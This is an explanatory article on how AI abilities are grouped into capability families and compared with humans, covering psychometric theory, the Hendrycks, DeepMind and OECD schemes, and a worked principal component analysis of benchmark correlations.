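# Grouping AI abilities into families and comparing them between models and humans

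## What a capability family is and what a comparison needs

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on hundreds of collections of questions and tasks, from school arithmetic to repairing software. To make the results readable, they group the abilities being tested into families such as reasoning, memory, social ability and physical ability. They then score each system on each family and often compare the scores with human performance. Much of this practice comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. Psychologists developed its methods over more than a century by testing people, and a method that is sound for people can mislead when applied to a computer program.

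The test results of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, show why it is useful to group abilities into families. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave it and nine other models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a clinical test of adult IQ. The test reports several index scores. The average person scores 100 on each, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. GPT-4o scored 141 on verbal comprehension, higher than 99.7% of people, and 150 on working memory, the top of the scale. It scored 58, at the 0.3rd percentile, on perceptual reasoning, where the test taker completes visual patterns and picks out the pieces that make up a shape. Its verbal and perceptual scores differ by 83 points, a gap found in about 0.2% of the people in the test's reference sample.

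The paper reports no overall IQ because that figure requires tests of processing speed, which the researchers saw no faithful way to give to a program. Averaging the three available indices gives GPT-4o 116, the score of a fairly bright adult, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 101, almost exactly the human average. But Gemini's three scores are 114, 139 and 50. A reader who saw only the 101 would expect it to be about average both at handling diagrams and at repeating lists of digits, when it is far below average at the first and far above average at the second.

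These models are old, and the visual weakness has shrunk since. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) uses harder tests of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 80% of the items correctly on two of the picture tests, where Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 29% and 53%. But the paper scales these tests against other models and reports no human results on them, so nobody can convert the 80% into a human percentile to see how far the old gap has closed.

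Single scores are still popular and can be useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model one number, which is a reasonable way to follow the overall pace of progress. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). A website called AI IQ averages four dimensions into one "IQ" per model. According to VentureBeat (2026), it calculates an IQ even for a model with scores on only two of the four, and deliberately lowers the estimate to allow for the missing scores. This IQ may rank models sensibly, but it is little help to someone who needs to know whether a model can read a chart.

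### Tasks, benchmarks, capabilities and families

A task is a single thing to do, such as picking the reverse of the string 5, 1, 1, 8, 1, 1 from four options. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the 2026 tests, for example, has 18 such reversals, with increasingly long strings. A capability is what a system can do over a range of tasks, in this case holding a sequence and rearranging it. Researchers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from test results, and the inference can be wrong. A capability family is a group of capabilities that researchers class together. Most would put this one under working memory, along with other ways of keeping information in mind and operating on it.

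Reports of AI results often treat a benchmark score as a direct measure of a capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that users care whether a system can do mathematics, since that determines whether it can file their taxes, and do not really care how it does on any particular set of problems. A score can misrepresent the capability if the model saw the questions during training or the answer key contains errors. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem may also shift the score a good deal.

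Capabilities can be grouped into families using a theory of how the mind works or using test data. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to measure how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, takes the first approach. It groups "theory of mind" (working out what other people believe and want) with deduction and planning, on the grounds that all three involve the flexible control of attention on new problems. The second approach puts two capabilities in the same family if test takers who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

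The answers can disagree, and the second depends on who took the tests, because a correlation describes a particular group of test takers. In people, verbal, memory and visual scores all correlate positively. Among the 2024 models, verbal and working-memory scores also correlated positively, but the pattern did not hold once Galatzer-Levy and colleagues added the visual tests. Only six of their models could take those tests, so this result is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that a family found in people exists in models.

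### How psychology came to its families

The search for families in test scores goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists now call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single unobserved variable accounts for the pattern.

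Such a variable is a factor, meaning an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations between test scores. A test's loading on a factor is the strength with which its score depends on that factor. In the standard model, which Kearns sets out, the scores of one test taker satisfy

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of test scores, f the (shorter) list of that test taker's factor values, L the table of loadings, and e the error, which covers everything peculiar to a test or to the day. With one factor, scores in standard units and unrelated errors, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. If vocabulary loads 0.8 and visual puzzles load 0.6, the two tests correlate at 0.48. So a single factor on which every test loads positively gives a positive manifold.

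The general factor, or g, is the single factor that accounts for the most shared variation across all tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimates that it accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in a typical set of tests given to people. Later work mostly concerned the remaining variation. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed methods that allow for several factors at once. Raymond Cattell split general ability into fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have accumulated. His student John Horn added further broad abilities and rejected the idea of a general factor above them.

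In 1993, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arrived at three levels of ability. Narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, are in the middle, and the general factor is at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory merges this scheme with Cattell and Horn's. Most of the "families" in AI evaluation come from the middle level.

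Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of the co-authors, Kevin McGrew, is a leading exponent of the theory, so this is not a neutral verdict. However, designers of most major clinical intelligence tests have moved towards the theory since the late 1990s. The theory has rivals. In 2005 Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard found that an older division into verbal and perceptual abilities fitted their data better than Carroll's scheme or Cattell and Horn's, but still not well, so they revised it.

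The fit is even more doubtful for models. Kearns describes how the psychologists Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark scores of 591 language models into CHC abilities. They found no acceptable fit and settled for a general factor plus one factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

### Two readings of the general factor

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary, a single number that captures much of the correlation between test scores. Psychological g is the causal claim that some single capacity makes people better or worse at everything. Spearman leaned towards the causal claim, though he had trouble saying what the factor measured. Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that he thought of it as "mental energy".

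One common cause would produce a positive manifold, but so would several other arrangements, so the statistic does not establish the cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that any two tests correlate because they happen to share some. On the "mutualism" account, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason about new subjects. The "process overlap" account, like Thomson's, explains the correlations by processes that different tests share. Defenders of all three accounts can accept psychometric g and deny that it has a single cause.

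The same dispute arises for AI models, but the possible explanations are different. Nearly all current language models share a basic design and learn by predicting text, and a general factor that arose from this would be something like a real common cause. It might equally arise because developers train their models on much the same internet text, or because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Finding a general factor in models therefore doesn't by itself show that they have general intelligence.

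Correlations between tests also don't show how high any test taker scores, only how test takers rank against each other. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70% on vocabulary and 12, 8 and 4% on visual puzzles. The correlation between the two tests is perfect, but all three models score poorly on the puzzles. For the same reason, two findings in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) are compatible: 156 language models show one general factor across ten benchmarks, and such models still struggle with tasks that people find trivial.

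A jagged profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses much more uneven than is usual in people. GPT-4o's Wechsler scores are one example. Hendrycks and colleagues found another in GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. It got full marks on their mathematics component and none on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Its total score was 57%.

The comparison with people is part of the definition. Wechsler scores suit this comparison because they are scaled by how much people's scores vary, so a gap of 83 points is wide by a known standard. Raw percentages do not allow the same inference, because a model that scores 90% on one benchmark and 50% on another may have a weakness, or the second benchmark may be harder for everyone.

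### What a test measures, and in whom

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. (A "construct" is any theoretical quantity, such as openness to experience or mathematical reasoning, that can't be measured directly the way height can.) Part of the evidence for it comes from correlations. In Kearns's example, models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, which is called convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If the geography quiz predicts mathematics scores just as well, the benchmarks may be measuring some general facility with benchmarks, and there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical capability.

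Correlations between scores are not enough to compare models with humans, as the Wechsler results illustrate. In the Digit Span subtest, an examiner reads out numbers and the person repeats them from memory. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues typed the numbers into the prompt. They acknowledge that converting some subtests to text gave models an advantage, because a model has the full text available while it answers. A person who could look at the digits would do very well too. It seems fair to doubt that GPT-4o's 150 measures what a human 150 measures, even if the scores correlate closely.

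The error can also run the other way. The 2026 tests contain 39 algebra problems about balanced scales, once in words and once in pictures, built on the same equations. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 24 of them in words and 11 in pictures. Anyone who had used only the picture version would have underrated its algebra, since a wrong answer there may come from poor reasoning or from misreading the image. (Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 in either form.)

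A comparison with people also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks given to the model. The Wechsler scale provides one through norms from a large sample. Hendrycks and colleagues instead take a "well-educated adult" as their standard, which describes a kind of person and sets a level to reach. Researchers can use this standard to argue that a model falls short of that level, but not to assign the model a percentile.

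### The four decisions

Comparing models with people, or with each other, by capability family requires choosing the families, the tests that represent each one, and the people to compare with, and deciding what makes the scores comparable. The same model can look quite different depending on these choices.

The choice of families determines which abilities a comparison can measure. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten equally weighted families. They deliberately leave out movement and touch, and social ability appears mainly as one item under reasoning. The overall score of 57% therefore tells a reader little about robotics or negotiation.

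Each family then has to be represented by tests, and practical limits often determine which ones. The Wechsler perceptual index normally includes a task with physical blocks, which a chatbot cannot manipulate, so the study used the scale's own alternative, a puzzle about balancing weights. GPT-4o did much better on this puzzle than on any other visual subtest, so its index score of 58 is partly due to the substitution, which was not made to help the model.

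Even with a good test, the comparison depends on which people the model is compared with. The Wechsler manual has separate norms for different ages, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used those for ages 25 to 29. A model has no age, so any age band would have been arbitrary, and the same answers can earn a different index score under another band. Specialists, or paid volunteers on a website, would also give a different baseline.

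Comparability is the hardest of the four. At a minimum, it requires comparable testing conditions. Some models answered the spoken-style instruction to listen by saying that they were text-based and could not hear, which is no evidence about their memory either way. Comparisons between two models must also account for the harness, the software around a model during a test, because a model with a calculator and one without are not taking the same arithmetic test. Comparability also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both populations. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues themselves warn in 2026 against assuming that abilities have the same structure in a model as in a brain. If that structure differs, a model and a person can give identical answers under identical conditions and still differ in the ability the test is supposed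 to measure.

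## Choosing families from theories of human cognition

An easy way to list capability families is to borrow them from the study of human thinking. Three recent schemes do this on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues made theirs to measure how far AI is from human-level general intelligence. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to compare a system's strengths and weaknesses with those of people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, wanted to inform governments about work and schooling. All three lists cover reasoning, memory and vision, but they differ on where social ability belongs and whether to include physical skill. A model's weakest family under one scheme may not look weak under another.

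### Ten domains from CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and level of its thinking. To measure this, they adapted the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score" out of 100.

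Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule from feedback alone, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the taker sorts cards and learns only whether each choice was right. The headings come from CHC theory, but the researchers chose the points themselves. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings would be reasonable.

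The scheme is a set of task descriptions with examples, without a fixed dataset. For one of the memory items, a grader might ask the system what the two of them discussed with a colleague yesterday. Anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to keep the scheme useful for longer than a fixed benchmark, which developers can train on and which usually covers its subject incompletely. However, two careful graders may give the same model different scores.

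The researchers leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. They also leave out specialist skills of economic value, so the score isn't a forecast of automation. They give social ability no domain of its own, arguing that the other domains already contain it: commonsense knowledge covers part of empathy, image captioning requires reading facial expressions, and reasoning includes theory of mind. These domains cover understanding people reasonably well, but they cover much less of the ability to act on that understanding, for instance by calming an angry customer.

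The total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would be roughly like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores with the total.

### Eight faculties and two combinations

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's framework. The researchers drew on a wider literature than CHC theory does, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought, and picked out the "faculties" that seemed important for intelligent behaviour. They did not derive the list from any single theory or statistical procedure. One of them, Isaac Galatzer-Levy, also led the Wechsler study of GPT-4o.

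Eight of the faculties are basic. Perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning have roughly their everyday meanings. Generation is producing outputs, including speech, text and movement. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking, for example by judging how likely an answer is to be right. Executive functions are abilities such as planning, suppressing a habitual response and switching between tasks, which keep behaviour directed at a goal.

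Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, meaning they draw on several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues added them because a system also has to combine its abilities. A model could do well on separate tests of memory, planning and reasoning and still fail at a problem that needs all three.

They acknowledge that the faculties overlap. For example, they separate learning from memory, so a system that recalls old facts perfectly but can't take in a correction fails at learning, while one that takes in the correction but has lost it a week later fails at memory. In practice, an evaluator may struggle to tell these failures apart. Deliberate control of attention is listed here under attention, although researchers often also count it as an executive function. Working memory is listed under executive functions, despite its name, because manipulating information in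 the head takes attention and sometimes reasoning as well as memory.

Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, since it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but they want evaluators to record it on every kind of task. They also leave out creativity because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and test it objectively when people disagree about what makes a new thing good. They include some of its ingredients instead, such as mental flexibility and knowledge of the world. Finally, they set aside what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, so a model's tendency to take risks needs separate tests.

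The framework is meant to produce a profile that shows where a system falls in the range of human scores on each faculty, with no weights or total score. So far, the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce real profiles, and they find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

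### Nine scales for governments

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the indicators describe abilities, although labour economists usually divide jobs into tasks. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for a policymaker to follow. Most tasks also need several abilities, which an advance in AI may affect quite differently.

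Of the nine indicators, four concern thinking: problem solving, creativity, metacognition (grouped with critical thinking), and a combined scale for memory, learning and knowledge. Language, vision and social interaction have a scale each. The last two are physical: manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (acting independently in a physical environment). The OECD grounds all nine in human psychology, but they also reflect the divisions of AI research. The language scale, for instance, follows the range of applications that AI researchers work on, and there is a scale for vision but none for hearing.

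Each indicator is a five-level scale of increasing difficulty for AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers all aspects of the corresponding human ability. The levels in between are supposed to mark differences in kind. On the OECD manipulation scale, a robot at level 1 can move cereal boxes from known positions in a warehouse. At level 2 it can pick toy blocks off a table, at level 3 set the table for a meal, and at level 4 unload a dishwasher. At level 5 it can help a person get dressed.

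AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which any system performs robustly and reliably. Different systems may earn the ratings for vision and language, so the nine ratings together describe the state of the art, not any single system. In November 2024, the ratings were between 2 and 3. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The core group used formal tests where these existed and expert judgement where there were none, as was often the case for social interaction and creativity.

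Different teams wrote the scales, using different methods. The vision team sampled 120 computer-vision applications and collected judgements on 32 component skills. The OECD rating for knowledge, learning and memory comes from examining how systems are built and inferring what they could store or learn. The levels of the metacognition scale describe how demanding a task is, while most other scales describe what a system can do.

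The human standard also varies between scales. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators. On the manipulation scale, level 5 matches a skilled human. The OECD lists this inconsistency among the things to fix. Until it is fixed, a 3 for both vision and creativity does not mean that AI is equally close to people in both.

The scales stop at human ability. The OECD may later extend them to abilities that people lack, as opposed to things AI does faster or more accurately than people. It drafted an indicator of consciousness but left it out of the release.

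### From scales to occupations

A scheme built from human abilities can also describe what a job requires, and the OECD has used its scales to do this, starting with teaching. OECD analysts compared teachers' tasks with the levels on the scales for language, problem solving and social interaction, and judged that some of the tasks need social interaction at level 5. They called these judgements tentative. To cover more jobs, they proposed a survey asking people who know an occupation to judge the levels it requires.

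*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (OECD working paper, 2026) extends the comparison to all nine scales and, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), to roughly 900 occupations. It introduces an "AI Capability Gap" index, which measures the distance between what an occupation requires and what current AI can do. An occupation with a small gap counts as highly exposed. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales-related work, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Gaps are larger in jobs that depend on judgement, dealing with people or varied physical activity.

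Food preparation is a surprising entry on that list, because unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task and the OECD's experts put robots at level 2 for manipulation in late 2024. It may be there because kitchen jobs require fairly low levels on most of the other scales, which would keep the total small even if the physical gap alone were enough to stop a robot from doing the work. Like the AGI score, a total over nine scales can hide a single decisive shortfall. The OECD separately cautions that the index does not predict job losses, which will also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

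### Where each scheme puts the same ability

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues (DeepMind) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | On-the-spot reasoning (2 points of 100) | Social cognition | Problem solving, from level 3; also part of social interaction |
| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning (1 point) | Executive functions | No scale; appears in problem solving and robotic intelligence |
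| Working memory | A domain of its own | Executive functions | No scale; part of knowledge, learning and memory |
| Long-term memory | Two domains, storage and retrieval; facts come under general knowledge | Memory; acquiring new knowledge comes under learning | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Creativity | No domain; fluency of ideas comes under memory retrieval | Not a faculty; mental flexibility comes under executive functions | A scale of its own |
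| Speed | A domain of its own | Not a faculty; recorded on all kinds of task | No scale; time limits appear in manipulation |
| Bodily action | Excluded, apart from moving a pointer (under speed) | Generation, as motor control | Two scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence |

The schemes come closest to agreeing on long-term memory. Creativity, speed and bodily action each have their own family in only one scheme, so a reader following progress in robotics, for example, will learn little from the ten CHC domains.

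Planning is easier to overlook. Much of the commercial interest in AI agents is in using them for long jobs with many steps, and Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with these. Yet planning is worth only one point out of 100 in the AGI score, so the total would barely change if a model lost the ability to plan.

Families with the same name can also cover different abilities. GPT-4o reached the top of the Wechsler scale for working memory by repeating and rearranging strings that it received as text. Hendrycks and colleagues give only 2 of their 10 working-memory points for text, and the other 8 for sounds, images and video, and combinations of these. A model with a perfect memory for digits could therefore score poorly on their test of working memory.

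### A negotiation in all three schemes

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI model to negotiate the price and delivery date of parts with a human supplier over a week of emails. The model writes clearly and does the arithmetic correctly, and when a tester asks what the supplier probably wants, it answers correctly. But it concedes every time the supplier pushes. By Thursday it has also forgotten a discount the supplier offered on Monday, and it pays too much.

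Hendrycks and colleagues include no item for negotiation, so an evaluator has to divide the episode into parts. The emails count towards reading and writing, the sums towards mathematics, and the guess about the supplier towards reasoning. The forgotten discount counts against long-term memory storage. Conceding under pressure has no obvious place in the scheme. One of the nearest items asks for ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, and it counts towards memory retrieval because it tests how easily ideas come to mind. The resulting profile therefore shows a weakness in memory.

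The scheme would also be lenient if the model completely failed to infer what the supplier wanted. Theory of mind is worth 2 points, so the model could still score 8 out of 10 for reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues list negotiation under social cognition, and define it as working with others towards goals that are misaligned or in conflict. The bad deal now directly lowers the model's score for social cognition. Since this faculty is a composite, the evaluator can't tell the cause from the low score and has to look for it among the basic faculties. Giving in may be a failure to hold on to a goal, which is a weakness in executive functions. Forgetting the discount is a failure of memory, or of learning if the model never took it in.

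The OECD scheme spreads negotiation over several scales. Reading the other party and handling social problems belong to social interaction. The problem-solving scale includes theory of mind from level 3, but persuasion and conflict resolution only from level 5. Successfully arguing a point in a political debate is an example of level 3 creativity. The model would probably look weak in social interaction and problem solving.

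Part of its low social rating, though, would be unrelated to the deal. The social interaction scale also covers embodiment and having a distinct identity, on the grounds that full human interaction takes place between people who have bodies and meet again over time. The experts credited ChatGPT 4o for its social memory but placed it at level 2, noting that it had no body or sense of identity and only limited social perception. A text-only model's rating would be limited for the same reasons, even if it negotiated excellent deals by email.

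The choice of scheme matters here because a manager who saw only the profile in ten CHC domains would probably pay for a better memory system. The model would then remember Monday's discount but still concede whenever the supplier pushed.

### The argument over human categories

One reason to start from theories of human cognition is that they show where tests are missing. An evaluator who builds families from existing benchmarks will only find abilities that somebody has already thought to test. Burnell and colleagues, who drew their list from human cognition, noticed how few tests there are for attention and metacognition. Similarly, no benchmark was found that comprehensively covers the top two levels of the OECD manipulation scale.

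Psychologists have also designed tests for the human categories, many of them to separate one ability from another, and Hendrycks and colleagues use these tests. For working memory, they include the dual n-back test, in which the test-taker follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once and reports when an item matches an earlier one. However, a test that isolates an ability in people may not isolate it in a model, as the typed version of Digit Span showed. The OECD values standardised human tests mainly as inspiration for new tests of AI.

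Probably the best argument for human categories is that they provide a known reference point. Most readers have some idea of what an ordinary adult can do, but a score of 62% on a named benchmark means little to them. Human abilities also change slowly, and the OECD argues that a framework tied to them will stay informative while benchmarks with no human comparison go out of date, at least until AI surpasses the full range of human performance.

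The main argument against choosing families this way is that models have abilities with no human counterpart. People take in text through sight, hearing or touch, but a language model receives it directly as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text that often contain several letters. Burnell and colleagues point out that this makes reading easier in one way for a model than for a person, because the model doesn't have to pick the letters out of an image. But converting text into tokens also loses information, which they connect with the trouble models have had with spelling.

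This affects how an evaluator should interpret a wrong answer. A child who can't tell which letter is missing from a common word probably has trouble reading. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for letters, which they attribute to its difficulty with token-level understanding, yet it could read and write well. The two low scores belong to the same family, but they have different causes and predict different things about the rest of the child's and the model's reading.

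Generating images raises a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues count direct image generation among the abilities that AI has and people lack, along with perceiving the world by LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Hendrycks and colleagues take a well-educated adult as their standard, but they give 3 points for producing images and short videos, such as one of someone typing on a keyboard. An adult couldn't produce that video without a camera or a great deal of drawing, so their scheme includes something that adults cannot do in the same way.

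Human categories can also divide a model's abilities in the wrong place. People hold a handful of items in working memory and store other things for the long term. A model can keep an entire codebase in its context window, the text it can consult while it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as working memory, and they call using it to make up for missing long-term storage a "capability contortion". They object that this is inefficient and expensive, and that it fails on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

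Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, regard the division of memory into short-term and long-term mechanisms as specific to the human brain, and would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. If a system saved its emails with the supplier and reread them each morning, they could give it credit for remembering the discount, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would consider this a workaround. But Burnell and colleagues note that a system that looks up a historical date on the internet shows only that it can search.

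Another objection is that an attempt to fit 591 language models' results to CHC abilities failed. This counts most directly against the ten CHC domains, but the other two schemes also offer no evidence from models that the abilities within each family are related.

Burnell and colleagues anticipated much of this. They describe their list as a starting point and are certain that AI systems will develop capabilities that do not fit it neatly. They have already added text perception, requiring that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how evaluators would recognise a new capability and decide that it deserves a family. Every revision of the list will also make new profiles harder to compare with old ones.

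Much of the disagreement stems from different purposes for the comparison. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can do everything people can do needs a list of human abilities, and any other abilities the system has don't matter. The objections matter more when the aim is to explain a model's mistakes or to discover what it can do that people can't.

### Choosing a scheme by purpose

The ten CHC domains can be used to estimate quickly how far a particular model is from general human ability, because they already have items and points and one person can apply them by hand. A small difference between two models' totals may come from having different graders, so it is better for the same people to grade both. The scheme is a poor choice for robots or for jobs that mainly involve dealing with people.

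The DeepMind faculties are better suited to finding out why a system fails, because they separate basic abilities from combinations of them. They also take more work to use, because an evaluator has to find or write the tests and then give them to a sample of people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how weakness in a faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

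The OECD scales are useful for questions about employment or education because they cover physical work and are already linked to occupations. They suit statements about AI in general over several years, but their five broad levels are too coarse to separate two chatbots released a few months apart. A change in a rating may reflect a change in the experts' judgement as well as in the AI.

A company choosing a model for one job, such as negotiating the price of parts, should start by testing models on that job. Burnell and colleagues regard tests of a complete deployment as essential and say that cognitive tests can't replace them. The company could compare the prices each model negotiates, then use tests of cognitive faculties to investigate a bad result.

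With any of these schemes, it helps to decide where each ability belongs before seeing the scores, because an evaluator who decides afterwards can hide a weakness in a larger family. It also helps to publish results for the narrow abilities. A reader who thinks theory of mind is a social ability can then move its 2 points from reasoning to a social family.

To find out whether theory of mind in models goes with reasoning, with other social abilities or with neither, we have to check which scores rise and fall together across many models. Neither regrouping the abilities nor any theory of human cognition can settle this.

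## Deriving families from the correlations between model scores

A researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then uses a standard series of calculations to group the benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. The researcher has to make several choices along the way. Studies that followed this procedure have reported three families in one set of models and a single general factor in another.

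### From scores to correlations

The table of scores is hard to fill because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and few people run new ones on old models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the cells. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. A researcher can drop the incomplete models, which shrinks the table, or compute each correlation from the models that have scores on both benchmarks, which means different correlations are based on different groups of models.

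The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). If models average 60% on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with 75% gets a standardised score of +1.5. Every benchmark then has the same average and spread, so easy and hard tests count equally.

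Standardising scores can give weight to noise. If all the models in the table score between 95 and 97% on a benchmark, the differences between them are mostly luck, but standardising makes them look as large as the differences on other benchmarks. Krakauer therefore considers a benchmark useless for this kind of analysis once the best models score close to the maximum.

The correlation between two columns then comes from multiplying each model's two standardised scores, adding up the products and dividing by the number of models minus one. Suppose that a researcher has done this for four tests, two of reasoning (induction and deduction) and two of social ability (theory of mind and negotiation), with these invented results:

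| | Induction | Deduction | Theory of mind | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deduction | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Theory of mind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Negotiation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

The two pairs are easy to see with four tests, but 27 tests produce 351 correlations, so a researcher needs a method for finding the groups.

### Extracting components

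Principal component analysis (PCA) finds weighted sums of the test scores that vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would make any sum vary more. The first component is the sum that varies most. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until there are as many components as tests.

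The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. It equals the sum of all the cells in the correlation table after each cell is multiplied by the weights of its row and its column. In the example, the first component gives each test a weight of ½, so each cell is multiplied by ¼. The sixteen cells add up to 9.6 before weighting, so the eigenvalue is a quarter of that, or 2.4.

The second component has weights of ½ for the reasoning tests and −½ for the social ones, so it is high for models that are better at reasoning than at social tasks and low for models with the opposite profile. The eight cells that pair a reasoning test with a social test now count negatively, so the total is 4 + 3.2 − 2.4 = 4.8, and a quarter of that is 1.2.

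| Component | Weights (in the order of the table above) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2.4 | 60% |
| Reasoning against social | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 1.2 | 30% |
| Induction against deduction | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Theory of mind against negotiation | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.2 | 5% |

Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, here 4. Dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the component's share of the variance. A test's loading on a component is its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue. All four tests load 0.77 on the general component. The reasoning tests load 0.55 on the second component, and the social tests load −0.55.

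### How many to keep

Four components are no simpler than four tests, so the researcher keeps the large ones and discards the rest. The oldest rule in common use, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Each test has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test. In the example, the rule keeps the general component and the one that contrasts reasoning with social ability.

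The Kaiser criterion can keep components whose eigenvalues exceed 1 only by chance. Even if four tests were unrelated, their scores in a small group of models would correlate slightly, which would push the first eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this. The researcher shuffles each column separately so that the scores no longer belong to the right models, recalculates the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. The researcher then keeps only the components with larger eigenvalues than their counterparts in the shuffled tables.

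The number of families now depends on the number of models. With 500 models, shuffled versions of the example would rarely give an eigenvalue much above 1.1, so a researcher would keep both large components and report two families. With ten models and the same correlations, a second eigenvalue of 1.2 would often turn up by chance, so a researcher using a strict version of the rule would keep only the general component and report one family.

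Another rule is to plot the eigenvalues in order of size (a "scree plot") and look for the point where the curve flattens, though where it flattens is partly a matter of judgment. The Hull method compares solutions with different numbers of factors and picks the one beyond which extra factors improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity.

### Components and factors

Components and factors come from different statistical models, though many reports use the terms interchangeably. A component is a sum of observed scores, so it includes whatever is peculiar to each test, such as errors in the answer key. Factor analysis has a separate error term for each test's peculiarities, and its factors are meant to explain only what the tests share.

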